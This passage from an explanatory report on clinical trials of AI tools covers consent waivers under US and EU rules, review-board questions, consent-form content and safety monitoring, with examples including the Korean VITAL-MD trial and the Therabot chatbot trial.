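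Even a perfectly representative trial may reveal little about a small group. In a trial the size of Kenya's, a group making up 5% of patients would contribute about 470 people. With a 2% failure rate, the group would have about five treatment failures in the control arm. If the tool doubled that rate, it would have about nine in the AI arm, a difference that chance could easily produce. Researchers could recruit more people from the group, but that would expose more of them to a tool that might be worse for them.

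Leaving a group out protects its members only during the trial. The Kenyan researchers excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, so those patients faced no risk from the research. If clinics later use the tool for everyone, the excluded patients will be exposed to it without the evidence or monitoring that other patients had. Han and colleagues found little demographic reporting in published trials, so readers often can't judge who took part.

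### A panel divided over whether AI is different

In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked experts how seven established principles of research ethics apply to trials of autonomous AI. They used a Delphi study, which seeks agreement through repeated rounds of questions. They invited 24 people and 14 accepted, including patient advocates and specialists in eye disease, AI, bioethics and health policy. All were based in the United States.

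In the first round, 12 panellists answered open questions about a trial based on ACCESS. The researchers turned the answers into statements, which ten panellists rated from 1 to 5 in the second round. In the final round, 13 panellists discussed the results. A statement reached consensus if at least 80% of the raters agreed, so as few as eight people were enough.

Nine statements reached that level. The panellists agreed, for instance, that researchers should first compare the tool with an ophthalmologist's care, and that a trial should establish how its risks fall on different populations. They also agreed that patients should know about other possible uses of their data, such as drug development, and should have clearer ways to help evaluate AI tools. Two further statements had moderate support, between 60% and 80%, including one on the need for a new ethical framework that does more to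 anticipate a tool's later effects.

Four statements split the panel almost evenly, and three of these concerned whether AI trials differ from other trials. Some panellists thought AI was different because results might not transfer to other sites, or because a tool's benefit depends heavily on access to further care. Others replied that bias, poor consent and lack of access have long affected trials of ordinary treatments. In the final discussion, the panellists agreed that some differences existed, but did not agree on how large they were or whether the ethical framework needed to change. Most respondents to the first survey saw little difference between AI research and other medical research on equipoise.

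The disagreement has limited practical importance. At least 80% of the raters agreed that knowing whether an AI tool will work in other places and populations is a key problem, and a committee can require researchers to address it whether or not drug trials have the same problem. A separate framework could even do harm if committees concentrated on questions specific to AI and neglected ordinary ones about trial design.

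One panellist asked what should happen to children whose AI screening is positive but who never see a specialist. The researchers could just count these children, or they could make the appointments for them. Making the appointments protects the children, but the trial was supposed to find out whether AI screening leads to more follow-up, and it can't do so if the researchers arrange the follow-up themselves. A reasonable compromise would be to wait for a period set in advance, record who has seen a specialist, and then help everyone who hasn't.

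The panel was small and its example was a screening tool that the FDA had already authorised, so its conclusions may not carry over to a language model with unproven accuracy. Michael Abramoff, a co-author of the paper, is a director of and consultant to Digital Diagnostics, which makes the retinal screening system IDx-DR. His role warrants some caution about the choice of example, but most of the consensus statements would mean more work for developers, so they hardly favour the company.

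### Advice to committees and their ability to use it

Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, a director of regulatory affairs at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research, gave Kusterbeck ten questions that review boards should ask. They amount to the following:

- which tool the researchers will use, and what usual care is involved
- what data the developers used, and whether those data represent the patients in the trial
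- what the tool decides, whether clinicians can see the information behind its output, and whether they can ignore it
- what could go wrong, including bias and breaches of computer security, and how the researchers will reduce those risks
- how they will monitor safety

Nichol and colleagues make some of these more demanding. They want the protocol to compare the training data with the intended patients and identify any gaps before enrolment starts. The analysis plan should state in advance how large a difference in performance between groups would require researchers to modify the model, monitor it or not deploy it. Researchers should also check whether patients can get the care the AI recommends, and whether the tool would shift costs on to patients or poorly funded clinics.

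Earlier trials suggest that a committee should know how the model has performed at the hospital where it will be tested, and whether anyone may change it during the trial. Pahlevan-Ibrekic's list does not specifically cover either. Local performance data would have exposed the fault in the Toronto kidney model, and Google's researchers changed AMIE during its trial when it became too slow.

An ethics committee does not necessarily need an explanation of how the model reaches its answers. FitzGerald points out that researchers have ethically tested drugs and devices before anyone understood how they worked. An explanation matters more when the safety plan relies on clinicians to catch the model's errors, because they need some basis for doubting its output.

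There is little evidence on whether committees can judge the answers they get. Pahlevan-Ibrekic, an experienced official, believes that most American boards have the necessary expertise, and boards that don't can bring in a consultant. The article gives no data to support this opinion. The first Yale trial is a reason to doubt it, though more knowledge of machine learning would not have helped the trial's two boards, because the open question was how doctors would react to the alert.

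A committee's lack of information about a model may be as serious as its lack of expertise. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplies their electronic records, so the researchers applying to a committee may not know what data the developers used. If the supplier won't describe the data, an expert consultant can't judge them either, but the committee can ask for a silent trial first, which would at least show how the model performs on the hospital's own patients.

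## Consent: when patients are asked, told or neither

An ethics committee that approves a trial must also decide what the researchers have to tell patients. The default is informed consent, in which researchers explain the study and enrol only people who agree. Trials of clinical AI often depart from this because patients don't see the software working and it may be used for everyone on a ward.

### The five American criteria

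In the United States, a review board can waive consent only if it finds and records that a study meets five criteria. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) lists them for research under the Common Rule (45 CFR 46.116(f)). The FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) added the same five criteria to the agency's own rules (21 CFR 50.22), effective 22 January 2024.

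- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable private information or biological samples, researchers could not practicably do it with unidentifiable ones.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, researchers will give subjects additional pertinent information afterwards.

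People often misread the practicability requirement for waiving consent. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia warns its researchers that the research itself must be impracticable without the waiver, and that it is not enough to show that asking patients is impractical. The FDA accepts that research can meet this requirement if enrolling only people who consent would bias the results, or would delay the study long enough to raise ethical or scientific concerns. It does not accept an investigator's reluctance to ask as a reason. It also endorses a federal advisory committee's view that convenience, cost or speed alone should not decide whether research is impracticable.

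A trial of a live model can usually meet the requirement about identifiable information easily, since each alert has to reach the right patient's doctor. But the people who analyse the results may not need names.

The requirement about rights and welfare concerns the effect of not asking patients for consent, not the effect of the software. The FDA suggests that boards consider whether patients in general would be likely to object. The agency refused a request to require some form of notice to patients afterwards in every trial with a waiver, so each board decides when notice is appropriate.

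The FDA trusts boards to apply these criteria because boards have used most of them since 1991, but that experience doesn't show that they apply them consistently. The same advisory committee, SACHRP, reported in 2013 that boards struggle to interpret the criteria for a full waiver.

### Minimal risk compared with what

Research is minimal risk if the expected "probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort" are no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life, or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests. The definition does not specify whose daily life to use. Some commenters on the FDA's rule feared that review boards could use the dangers some groups already face to justify riskier research on them, but the FDA did not change the definition. The same problem arises with hospital patients, because almost any software would look safe compared with the risks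 a seriously ill person faces every day.

Others compare the research with the care patients would have had anyway. *Low risk pragmatic trials do not always require participants' informed consent* (Dal-Ré, Avendaño-Solà and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach, defining a low-risk trial as one that adds little or no risk to usual care. The HHS text gives this approach some support. Under it, a board should weigh only the risks and benefits that result from the research, not those of treatment the subjects would receive anyway. This instruction is in the general rules for approving research, not in the definition of minimal risk, so its bearing on waivers is open to argument.

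A board can use both baselines by first setting aside the risk of the patient's usual care, then asking whether the risk added by the research is greater than that of daily life. The added risk is close to zero in a trial of two licensed drugs that doctors already prescribe interchangeably, but it is unknown in a trial of an unvalidated model.

Suppose 10% of the patients whom the sepsis model would flag die under usual care, and the hospital designs its trial to detect a fall to 8%. The researchers must then believe that the model can change care enough to prevent two deaths per 100 of these patients. If it instead made care worse by the same amount, it would cause two extra deaths per 100, far more than the risk of daily life or a blood test. The board may have good reasons to think such harm unlikely, such as a silent trial with few errors, but it needs those reasons before it calls the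 risk minimal.

A trial can be in equipoise, with experts evenly divided over whether the model helps or harms, and still carry more than minimal risk. The definition of minimal risk counts possible harms without subtracting possible benefits.

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, propose multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity and by the uncertainty about both, where uncertainty is 1 divided by a confidence score between 0 and 1. At a confidence of 0.2, a 1% chance of harm counts as 5%. This stops people from treating a lack of evidence as a sign of safety. However, the formula applies the same multiplier to benefits, so a tool's expected benefit also grows as the evidence for it gets weaker, which makes little sense. Allen and colleagues designed the method for hospitals introducing AI tools, and their "minimal-risk"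 category is not the legal one.

If the FDA regulates the sepsis model as a significant-risk device, the trial probably cannot get a waiver of consent, because a waiver requires minimal risk and a device that could seriously endanger patients rarely meets that standard. A separate exception covers emergency research on patients in life-threatening situations who cannot consent, if there is no time to find someone to consent for them. It would not cover most ward patients, because the hospital could ask them at admission.

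### Stricter rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires informed consent in both commercial and academic investigations, except in emergencies, and has no waiver for minimal risk. MedDeviceGuide's *Informed consent medical device clinical trials guide*, a trade publication, lists some requirements of Article 63 that go beyond the usual American consent form. Both the subject and the investigator must sign, and subjects must receive information about compensation for damage.

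EU rules allow simplified consent in some cluster trials of authorised drugs, as Dal-Ré and colleagues explain, but the MDR has no equivalent for devices. A hospital could therefore find it easier to compare two drugs across its wards than to compare two warning scores, even if a mistake with the drugs would be more dangerous.

### Ways to ask or tell patients

Researchers have more choices than a signed form or silence.

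| Approach | When patients learn of the trial | Can they keep out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual written consent | Before it affects them | Yes, unless they agree they are not enrolled |
| Notice with opt-out | Before it affects them | Yes, if they object |
| Consent from clinicians only | Perhaps never | No |
| Telling patients afterwards | Once their part is over | No, though they may be able to withdraw their data |
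| Full waiver with no notice | Perhaps never | No |

Under American rules, every approach except individual consent needs a waiver or alteration of consent for the patients, so the study must meet the five criteria. A board can allow individual consent without a signature if the risk is minimal and the study involves nothing that normally needs written consent outside research.

The Kenyan trial used individual written consent, at the cost of excluding people who were too impaired to give it.

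In Sweden's MASAI trial, which compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists, women aged 40 to 80 learnt of the study from their screening invitation and were randomised unless they opted out (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). About 80,000 took part. Screening suits notice with an opt-out because every woman gets an invitation and has time to object. But a woman who only skims the invitation may be enrolled without having made a choice, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence of agreement. MASAI also began in April 2021, the month before the MDR took effect, so it is not a safe precedent for testing an investigational device in the EU today.

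The general consent form in Penda's earlier study resembles what Dal-Ré and colleagues call general notification, in which patients know that a clinic combines care with research but are not told about individual studies.

Asking only clinicians for consent protects the clinicians, who are often research subjects too, but they cannot consent on behalf of their patients. Asking only clinicians would be easier to justify in a trial where patients face little risk, such as one testing software that reorders clinicians' inboxes.

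Telling patients afterwards avoids influencing the result. At Yale, a letter after discharge would also have informed patients in the usual-care group about a kidney injury their doctors might have missed. When a trial finds possible harm, as the Yale trial did at two hospitals, patients who never learnt they were in it cannot ask whether it affected them.

### When asking would spoil the trial

The two strongest arguments for waiving consent are that asking patients would contaminate the control arm and that the patients who agree would differ from those who don't.

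Contamination was a serious problem at Yale because asking patients for consent would have revealed their kidney injury. It is a much weaker reason not to ask if researchers can do so before anyone has the condition. A notice telling every patient at admission that some doctors would receive automatic warnings about kidney function would not have revealed anyone's injury. The much smaller problem is that it might have led a few patients to ask about their kidneys.

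People may also behave differently when they know they are in a study (the Hawthorne effect). If people in both arms know equally little about who has the software, as in the Kenyan trial, the change should be similar in each arm. The comparison then stays fair, although the changed behaviour makes the trial less like ordinary care.

Selection bias is often the better argument. Dal-Ré and colleagues point out that recruiters may avoid people who seem anxious or who read or hear poorly, and that some patients refuse because a long form makes a study look dangerous. In hospital, the sickest patients often cannot consent.

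An invented example shows how much it can matter who consents to a trial. A hospital has 8,000 fairly well patients, of whom 2% die, and 2,000 very ill patients, of whom 20% die. A model prevents a quarter of the deaths among the very ill and has no effect on the fairly well. Three quarters of the fairly well patients consent, but only a quarter of the very ill do.

| | All patients | Patients who consent |
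|---|---|---|
| Fairly well | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Very ill | 2,000 | 500 |
| Expected deaths if nobody has the model | 560 | 220 |
| Expected deaths if everybody has it | 460 | 195 |
| Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients | 10 | about 4 |

A trial that enrolled only consenting patients would underestimate the benefit by more than half. If the model caused deaths among the very ill, the trial would underestimate the harm in the same way.

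The argument fails if the software would affect the missing patients much as it affects the others. It is also weaker if relatives can consent for patients who are too ill to do so, or if an opt-out would keep nearly everyone in. In a trial that randomises individuals after they consent, the two arms remain comparable even if few people agree. In cluster trials the arms are more likely to differ, because patients who already know which arm their ward is in may be more willing to join one arm than the other.

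Neither argument reduces a trial's risk. A trial must meet all five US criteria for a waiver of consent, so one that poses more than minimal risk cannot have a waiver, even if asking for consent would ruin the trial.

### Three reasons for a waiver in Korea

The Korean trial VITAL-MD relied on a full waiver of consent. The trial, described by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, tested DeepCARS, software that uses four routine vital signs to predict a patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Earlier studies had tested the software's accuracy at several hospitals, and a non-randomised trial had linked its use to 35% lower mortality in hospital, but its effect in a randomised trial was unknown. Some of the people who wrote the protocol work for VUNO, which makes the software.

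Four hospitals switched from conventional warning scores to DeepCARS one after another, in random order. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare each hospital before and after the switch. Recruitment ended in March 2026, and Kim and colleagues expected about 72,700 patients in total. The review boards of all four hospitals waived consent. The three reasons in the protocol correspond closely to three of the American criteria, although the boards were not applying American law.

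Kim and colleagues argue that the risk was minimal because the software supplements standard care with advice that staff need not follow, but elsewhere in the protocol they write that it replaces the conventional scores. Either use can distract staff or raise false alarms, but replacing the old score can also mean missing a patient it would have caught. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in cardiac arrests from 6.7% to 4.0% of flagged patients, or 27 fewer per 1,000. Software that could have such a large effect could plausibly do serious harm if it worked badly.

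It is reasonable to argue that the risk was still low. The hospitals kept their rapid response teams, and doctors could still use their own judgement. Kim and colleagues also cite a Cochrane review which found that conventional scores and response systems may do little to prevent arrests or deaths, so patients may have lost little when the old scores were withdrawn. But that argument depends on evidence about the scores and the software, and the fact that doctors could ignore the advice does not prove it.

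Kim and colleagues also argue that the waiver would not harm patients' rights or welfare, because the software did not restrict access to standard care. But the protocol describes monitoring with conventional scores as the standard of care, and gives this as a reason for not withholding it from the control group. After the switch, patients had the new score instead. The argument also doesn't address whether patients would mind not being asked. The trial had no patient or public involvement, partly because of the waiver, so Kim and colleagues had little evidence on this.

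The third reason, that individual consent was not feasible and might cause selection bias, is the most convincing. At 15 minutes a patient, asking 72,700 people would have taken about 18,000 hours. The FDA would not accept the time required as grounds for waiving consent, but it might accept the bias, since patients close to a cardiac arrest are often too ill to be asked. The hospitals would also have found it hard to respect refusals, because they would have had to keep the old scores running for everyone who objected.

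This is a good reason not to ask each patient for consent, but it does not justify telling patients nothing. A poster or a paragraph in the admission papers could have explained that the hospital was changing its warning system as part of a study. This would hardly have affected the result, because patients could not see their scores. Kim and colleagues describe no such notice and no plan to inform patients afterwards.

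### Whether patients have a right to know

AIM, a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, would have required such a notice. Its *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* accepts that many AI trials will qualify for a waiver, but argues that patients should at least know when a trial uses their data and may affect decisions about their care. Otherwise they may not realise they are in a trial, because they usually can't see the software. The group's main reason is that nobody yet understands the risks well, including how clinicians react to AI. The unexplained deaths in the Yale trial strengthen that argument.

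Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues against a general duty to disclose. A common argument for the duty is that models can be biased or perform badly in new places. Hatherley replies that an unreliable model should have a very narrow role or stay out of clinical practice until its usefulness is clear. In Hatherley's view, disclosure would shift responsibility from hospitals, regulators and developers to the patient, and it would be inconsistent to warn patients about a model's bias but not about the doctor's own.

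Another argument for a right to refuse AI is that patients may have rational concerns about how it will change society. Hatherley considers this far too broad, because it would also let patients refuse any other health care practice they had such concerns about, including the way insurers manage care.

These arguments concern software in ordinary care, and the main one does not apply to trials. A trial has to start before a model's usefulness is clear, because its purpose is to find that out. Patients in a trial also take on risk partly to produce knowledge that will help others, which gives them a stronger claim to be told. Hatherley's worry about responsibility does apply to trials. A signed form does not excuse a hospital for putting a badly tested model into care, and the HHS text forbids consent forms that appear to release anyone from liability for negligence.

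In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Michigan Law Review, 2026), Rodriguez argues that doctors providing ordinary care should have to tell patients when AI contributes meaningfully to a diagnosis or treatment decision. American courts ask what a reasonable patient would want to know, and have treated a change of surgeon or a trainee's participation as relevant. Rodriguez considers AI's contribution relevant in the same way. Doctors would not have to explain the algorithm or offer care without it. By this standard, most trials of decision support would require disclosure, since researchers would have little reason to test software they thought had no influence on care.

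Dal-Ré and colleagues give more weight to the risk that requiring consent will make useful trials impossible, so that doctors go on choosing between treatments without knowing which is better. They would allow a waiver of consent if a trial is impracticable without one, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. They also want patients to help judge the trial's social value.

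Dal-Ré and colleagues' argument is about authorised drugs that doctors already use, so it applies best to software already in use, such as the kidney-injury alerts that many hospitals already had. It applies less well to a new model that patients would encounter only because of the trial. Even for familiar drugs, they suggest informing patients through letters, posters or brochures, so in practice their position is compatible with AIM's. Together the two positions support a sensible rule that a board may sometimes waive consent but should rarely allow researchers to leave patients uninformed.

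### What surveys show about patients' wishes

The public generally prefers to be asked. In the surveys that Dal-Ré and colleagues reviewed, most people wanted written consent even for hypothetical low-risk trials, though up to 40% favoured spoken consent or general notification. American surveys also found that people who wanted to be asked changed their minds if asking would make the trial impractical. The surveys were about medicines, and respondents had to trust that the risk was low.

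Over half of American adults in a Gallup survey were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them, according to *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026). Patients were more open to this than clinicians assumed.

A board should not treat that result as a reason to waive consent. People can be comfortable with a supervised tool and still want to know that it is unproven, or that their doctor's access to it is decided at random. The condition of human oversight also matters, because clinicians in Kenya did not always judge the tool's advice well. Patients reassured by that oversight would probably want to know how well the oversight works.

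### What the consent form should say

American rules require a consent form to begin with the facts most likely to help someone decide whether to take part. Longer forms are not always better. SACHRP complained that many boards insist on statements of little or no value, such as that the only alternative is not to participate. For the sepsis trial, a useful form would cover the following points:

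- This is research. The software looks for signs of sepsis, and nobody knows whether using it will help patients, harm them or make no difference.
- Chance decides which wards use the software. The form should say whether patients will know which kind of ward they are on.
- The software reads certain parts of the patient's record and sends alerts and antibiotic advice to the doctor. A form for a language model should add that its advice can sound convincing and still be wrong.
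- Researchers have tested its accuracy on certain patients, and the form should say whether these included patients at this hospital and whether it did worse for any group. It should not call the software "accurate" without adding that accuracy may not lead to better care.
- A doctor decides whether to act on each alert, but may not notice every mistake. If the software can act without a doctor's approval, the form must say so prominently.
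- The software could miss sepsis, prompt unnecessary antibiotics or make staff less watchful when it is silent. There may also be risks that nobody has foreseen.
- The patient may get no benefit from taking part.
- Patients can refuse or leave at any time without losing any care to which they are entitled. The form should explain what happens then, because hiding the alerts for that patient is very different from running the software as before and leaving the patient out of the analysis.
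- The form names any outside company that will receive the patient's data, and says whether anyone may use the data for later research or to develop products.
- The researchers may change the software during the trial, and will tell patients about any important finding that might affect their willingness to continue.
- The form names the software's maker and the trial's funder, and discloses whether any of the researchers could profit. The American list of required contents does not include this, but a patient could reasonably want to know.
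- If the trial injures a patient, the form explains what treatment and compensation are available. American rules require this when the risk is more than minimal.
- The patient can contact a named person with questions or to report an injury, and can find out how to see the results.

If the board waives consent, the hospital can still use a poster or a page in the admission papers to tell patients that it is testing unproven software, how to object if they have that option, and whom to contact.

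## Safety monitoring while the trial runs

Once the trial starts, somebody has to check whether the unproven software is harming patients. Research staff follow up individual patients, engineers monitor the software, and the ethics committee receives reports of serious problems. Usually only a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) can compare patient outcomes between the two arms before the trial ends.

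### Who sits on the board and what it sees

The FDA's draft *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is the most recent American advice on these boards. The trial's sponsor usually appoints the members. They should have no other role in the trial and, apart from their fee, no continuing financial relationship with a commercial sponsor or its direct competitors. Most are clinicians from the relevant specialty or people experienced in running trials, and the board should include a statistician. People with strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable.

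The board works under a written charter, which it should ideally agree before the first patient enrols. The charter states what the board will review and when, how many members make a quorum, how it handles conflicts of interest and what it can recommend.

Committee meetings often have an open and a closed part. The sponsor and investigators can attend the open part, which covers matters such as recruitment and missing data. In the closed part, the committee members and the statistician who prepared the figures compare outcomes between the arms. The FDA wants almost no one else to see that comparison, because investigators who knew which arm was ahead might run the trial differently. It treats the data as unblinded even if the arms are labelled only A and B.

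The board can recommend continuing, changing, pausing or stopping the trial, but the sponsor decides. A sponsor that wants its product to succeed might resist bad news. The main safeguard is the ethics committee, which must receive significant new information, including the board's recommendations, and can suspend its approval. This safeguard matters most when a hospital tests its own model, because the same institution may be the sponsor, the developer and the clinicians' employer.

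### When a trial needs a board

FDA regulations require a board only for emergency research without consent. Other trials are covered only by guidance. The 2024 draft guidance had not taken effect as of July 2026, so the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) still applied. It generally recommends a board for any controlled trial, whatever its size, that compares deaths or major illness, but not for most clinical studies. It also suggests considering one when patients are at elevated risk of death, even if the trial measures something less serious. The 2024 draft "strongly recommends" a board whenever subjects are at risk of serious harm.

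The sepsis trial clearly qualifies, and would even if it measured only how quickly doctors gave antibiotics, because its patients could still die. A trial of software that reorders clinicians' inboxes probably would not qualify.

The international standard, EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), is less demanding, and under it a sponsor "may consider" a monitoring committee. If the sponsor sets one up, its members need relevant expertise and written procedures, and their conflicts of interest need to be managed. The guideline covers medicines, vaccines and biological products, so it does not govern a trial of software, but a software team could borrow its idea of acceptable ranges. The sponsor decides in advance how much an important measure may vary, and investigates if it varies more. For the sepsis model, one range might be that no more than 2% of alerts arrive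 over five minutes late.

A board is less useful if a trial enrols patients faster than the board can review their data. The Kenyan trial enrolled about 113 patients a day for 12 weeks. At a steady pace, the 1,000 patients who triggered the board's early review would have enrolled in nine days. By the time they had all completed 14 days of follow-up, the trial would have enrolled about 2,600. At the trial's overall rate of serious adverse events, the first 1,000 patients would have had only three or four across both arms. The review could have caught a gross failure but not a moderate rise in harm. For short trials with important safety concerns, the FDA suggests pausing recruitment while the board reviews the data.

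### What an AI trial adds

In its draft, the FDA says only that sponsors should assess whether the board needs expertise in informatics and technology. A board overseeing a trial of an AI model almost always needs it. A board of clinicians and statisticians might have concluded that the Toronto kidney model was useless, because few of them would have thought to check the format of the image files. The Yale trial showed that the board also needs someone who understands how clinicians react to software.

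The people who know a model best often work for its developer, so they cannot sit on the board. They can explain the model in the open session and leave before the closed one.

Software also makes it harder to keep results confidential. Engineers have to watch the model continuously, and a hospital's computer systems may show them which wards have the alerts and which patients have died, which is enough to work out how the trial is going. Engineers should therefore see the model's inputs, outputs and faults, but not outcomes by arm.

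### Six signals to watch

A board that meets every few months cannot catch a failed data feed the next day, so other people have to watch for problems that need a quicker response. The times in the table are rough estimates for a hospital trial like the sepsis example.

| Signal | How to measure it | How soon it shows | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to patients | Deaths and other serious events in each arm | Weeks to months | DSMB |
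| Wrong or unsafe outputs | Clinicians grade a random sample | Days to weeks | Trial physicians |
| Input failures and drift | Missing values, delays and changes in the data | Hours for a fault, months for gradual change | Engineers |
| Clinicians following bad advice or ignoring good advice | Reviewers compare the advice with what clinicians did | Weeks | Lead investigator |
| Alert burden | Alerts per shift and the share dismissed | Days | Trial team and ward managers |
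| Control patients exposed by mistake | Access logs | Same day | Engineers |

The FDA draft recommends giving the board summaries of serious adverse events by arm, along with data on benefit, so it can weigh harms against benefits. In the trial with extra deaths at two Yale hospitals, the board saw only pooled figures, which is a reason to split these summaries by site as well. Splitting them produces more false alarms. If each of six hospitals has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26%. An excess of events at one site is therefore usually a reason to investigate further before deciding whether to stop the trial.

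A sample of outputs should include cases in which the software found nothing wrong, as well as alerts. The timing of the review also matters, because a review after the trial cannot protect the people who took part. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a randomised trial of a generative version of Woebot, a mental health chatbot. After the trial, the researchers reviewed all the text it had generated and found no failures of its technical guardrails. That is reassuring, but a reply can pass the guardrails and still be poor advice.

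Drift is a gradual change in patients, data or care that makes a model less accurate. Engineers often look for it by checking calibration, but a model that changes outcomes will lose some calibration even if it is helping. A randomised trial can get round this problem by running the model silently in the control arm. If calibration gets worse there, something other than the model has changed. If it gets worse only where clinicians see the output, the model is probably changing outcomes, and the board needs to find out whether they are getting better or worse.

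There is little evidence on how well safety monitoring of clinical AI works in practice. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for studies of how clinical AI performs and how hospitals oversee it after development. They found only 18 studies up to February 2026, and few of these monitored a model in live use. Monitoring was easier to act on when it was linked to a set way of correcting the problem. A trial's plan should therefore name who responds to each signal and what they may do, including who can switch the model off at any hour.

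How often clinicians accept the software's advice means little by itself. A 90% acceptance rate is alarming if the advice is wrong, so reviewers have to judge both the advice and the response, as they did for 1,000 red alerts in Kenya. Coaching is the obvious remedy if clinicians respond badly, but it becomes part of what the trial is testing, so the team should decide beforehand whether to offer it.

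Alert burden is easier to count, although the simplest measures are crude. Agweyu and colleagues report that the median consultation in Kenya lasted 11 minutes in both arms, so the tool did not slow clinicians down much. It could still have distracted them, which consultation times would not show. The Yale researchers suggested distraction as one possible explanation for the extra deaths.

Control patients can be exposed to the model through a wrong setting, as happened briefly in Kenya, or because clinicians pass on what they have learnt from the software. This exposure can hide harm as well as benefit, though researchers mostly worry about missing a benefit. If a model causes ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients and a fifth of the control patients are exposed to it, the trial will show an excess of only about eight per 1,000.

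### Why harm is hard to attribute

Some injuries are so characteristic of drug reactions that a single case may be enough to implicate the drug. The FDA gives the example of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. Harm from advisory software is rarely so easy to trace, because a missed diagnosis or a late antibiotic looks the same whether the software misled the doctor or the doctor was busy, tired or wrong.

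Suppose a patient dies of sepsis after the model gave no alert and the doctor started antibiotics six hours late. To decide whether the model was responsible, a reviewer has to know whether the doctor would have acted sooner without it, and even the doctor may not know that. Since the doctor made the final decision, the reviewer could record a clinical error and classify the death as unrelated to the software. If reviewers always reason this way, the trial will never attribute a death to decision support, even if doctors rely on it heavily.

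It would be better to ask whether the model's output, or the lack of one, could have contributed to the event. American device rules allow this, because they cover unanticipated serious effects "caused by, or associated with" a device. In a trial under an investigational device exemption, the sponsor must evaluate such an effect and report the results to the ethics committees within ten working days of first learning of it.

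To judge whether the software's advice contributed to a bad outcome, reviewers need a log of what it displayed, when, and whether the doctor opened it. But the log also reveals which arm the patient was in, which could bias a reviewer who is classifying outcomes. In the Kenyan trial, the physicians who decided whether treatment had failed did not know the clinician's arm and could not see the tool's advice. This protected the comparison between the arms, but it also meant they could not tell whether the advice had contributed to a failure. A trial therefore needs two reviews, one without the log to classify outcomes and another with it to look for causes. The second should also cover the control arm, so that reviewers can compare errors made with the software to those doctors make without it.

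### Judging cases and comparing rates

In a trial with 5,000 patients in each arm, 100 might die with usual care and 130 with the model. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20. Reading the 130 records might reveal nothing unusual, as at Yale, because the extra deaths would be from the same illnesses as the others. The FDA draft likewise says that when an event is common among the patients being studied, only a comparison of rates can show whether the product made it more frequent.

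However, comparing rates is a slow way to detect harm. Halfway through the imaginary trial, the board might see 65 deaths against 50. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The board would have reason for concern, but would find it hard to justify stopping the trial on that evidence alone.

Comparing event rates is also a poor way to find rare harms. If a software fault kills one patient in 10,000, the expected number of deaths from it in the imaginary trial is 0.5, which is too few for any statistical comparison to detect. But if a patient does die, a reviewer who reads that patient's record may see that the software recommended ten times the correct dose. Case review is therefore better for finding rare, glaring errors, while comparing the arms is better for finding a small increase in a common event. Investigators who have only reviewed cases should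 not report that the software caused no serious events, because they could have missed a small increase in common ones.

### Live supervision in the Therabot trial

A board reviews what has already happened to groups of patients. When software talks directly to patients, a single message could put someone in danger within minutes, so some trials also have people monitor the software as it runs. In the Boston study of Google's AMIE, a physician watched each conversation and could interrupt. The trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, lasted weeks for each participant and used looser supervision.

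The Therabot trial appeared in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, the researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

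If Therabot detected talk of suicide, for example, it automatically displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. National Elf Service's appraisal of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, explains that trained staff also checked all of Therabot's replies, but only after it had sent them. Therabot was therefore autonomous AI despite this monitoring. If a reply was inappropriate, staff contacted the participant to correct it.

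Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a reply, such as when Therabot gave medical advice. Whether these 28 interventions are a lot depends on whether they are compared with the number of messages or the number of people. About 101 people used the app and sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in all, so staff intervened about once per 1,000 messages. There was also about one intervention for every four people assigned to Therabot, although some participants may have needed several.

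The 13 corrections probably understate how often Therabot's replies fell short of best practice. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that over 90% of replies from earlier versions had followed it. If even 5% of the trial's replies did not, that would be about 1,300 replies. The chatbot may have improved enormously, but more likely staff corrected only the replies that seemed to matter.

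Dartmouth announced that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression. That figure is not adjusted for improvement in the control group, who were on a waiting list. After four weeks, scores on a standard 27-point depression scale had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points in the control group, a difference of 3.5. This is still a worthwhile result, but people on a waiting list get no treatment, so the trial cannot show that Therabot is as good as a therapist.

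### Using the chatbot without the staff

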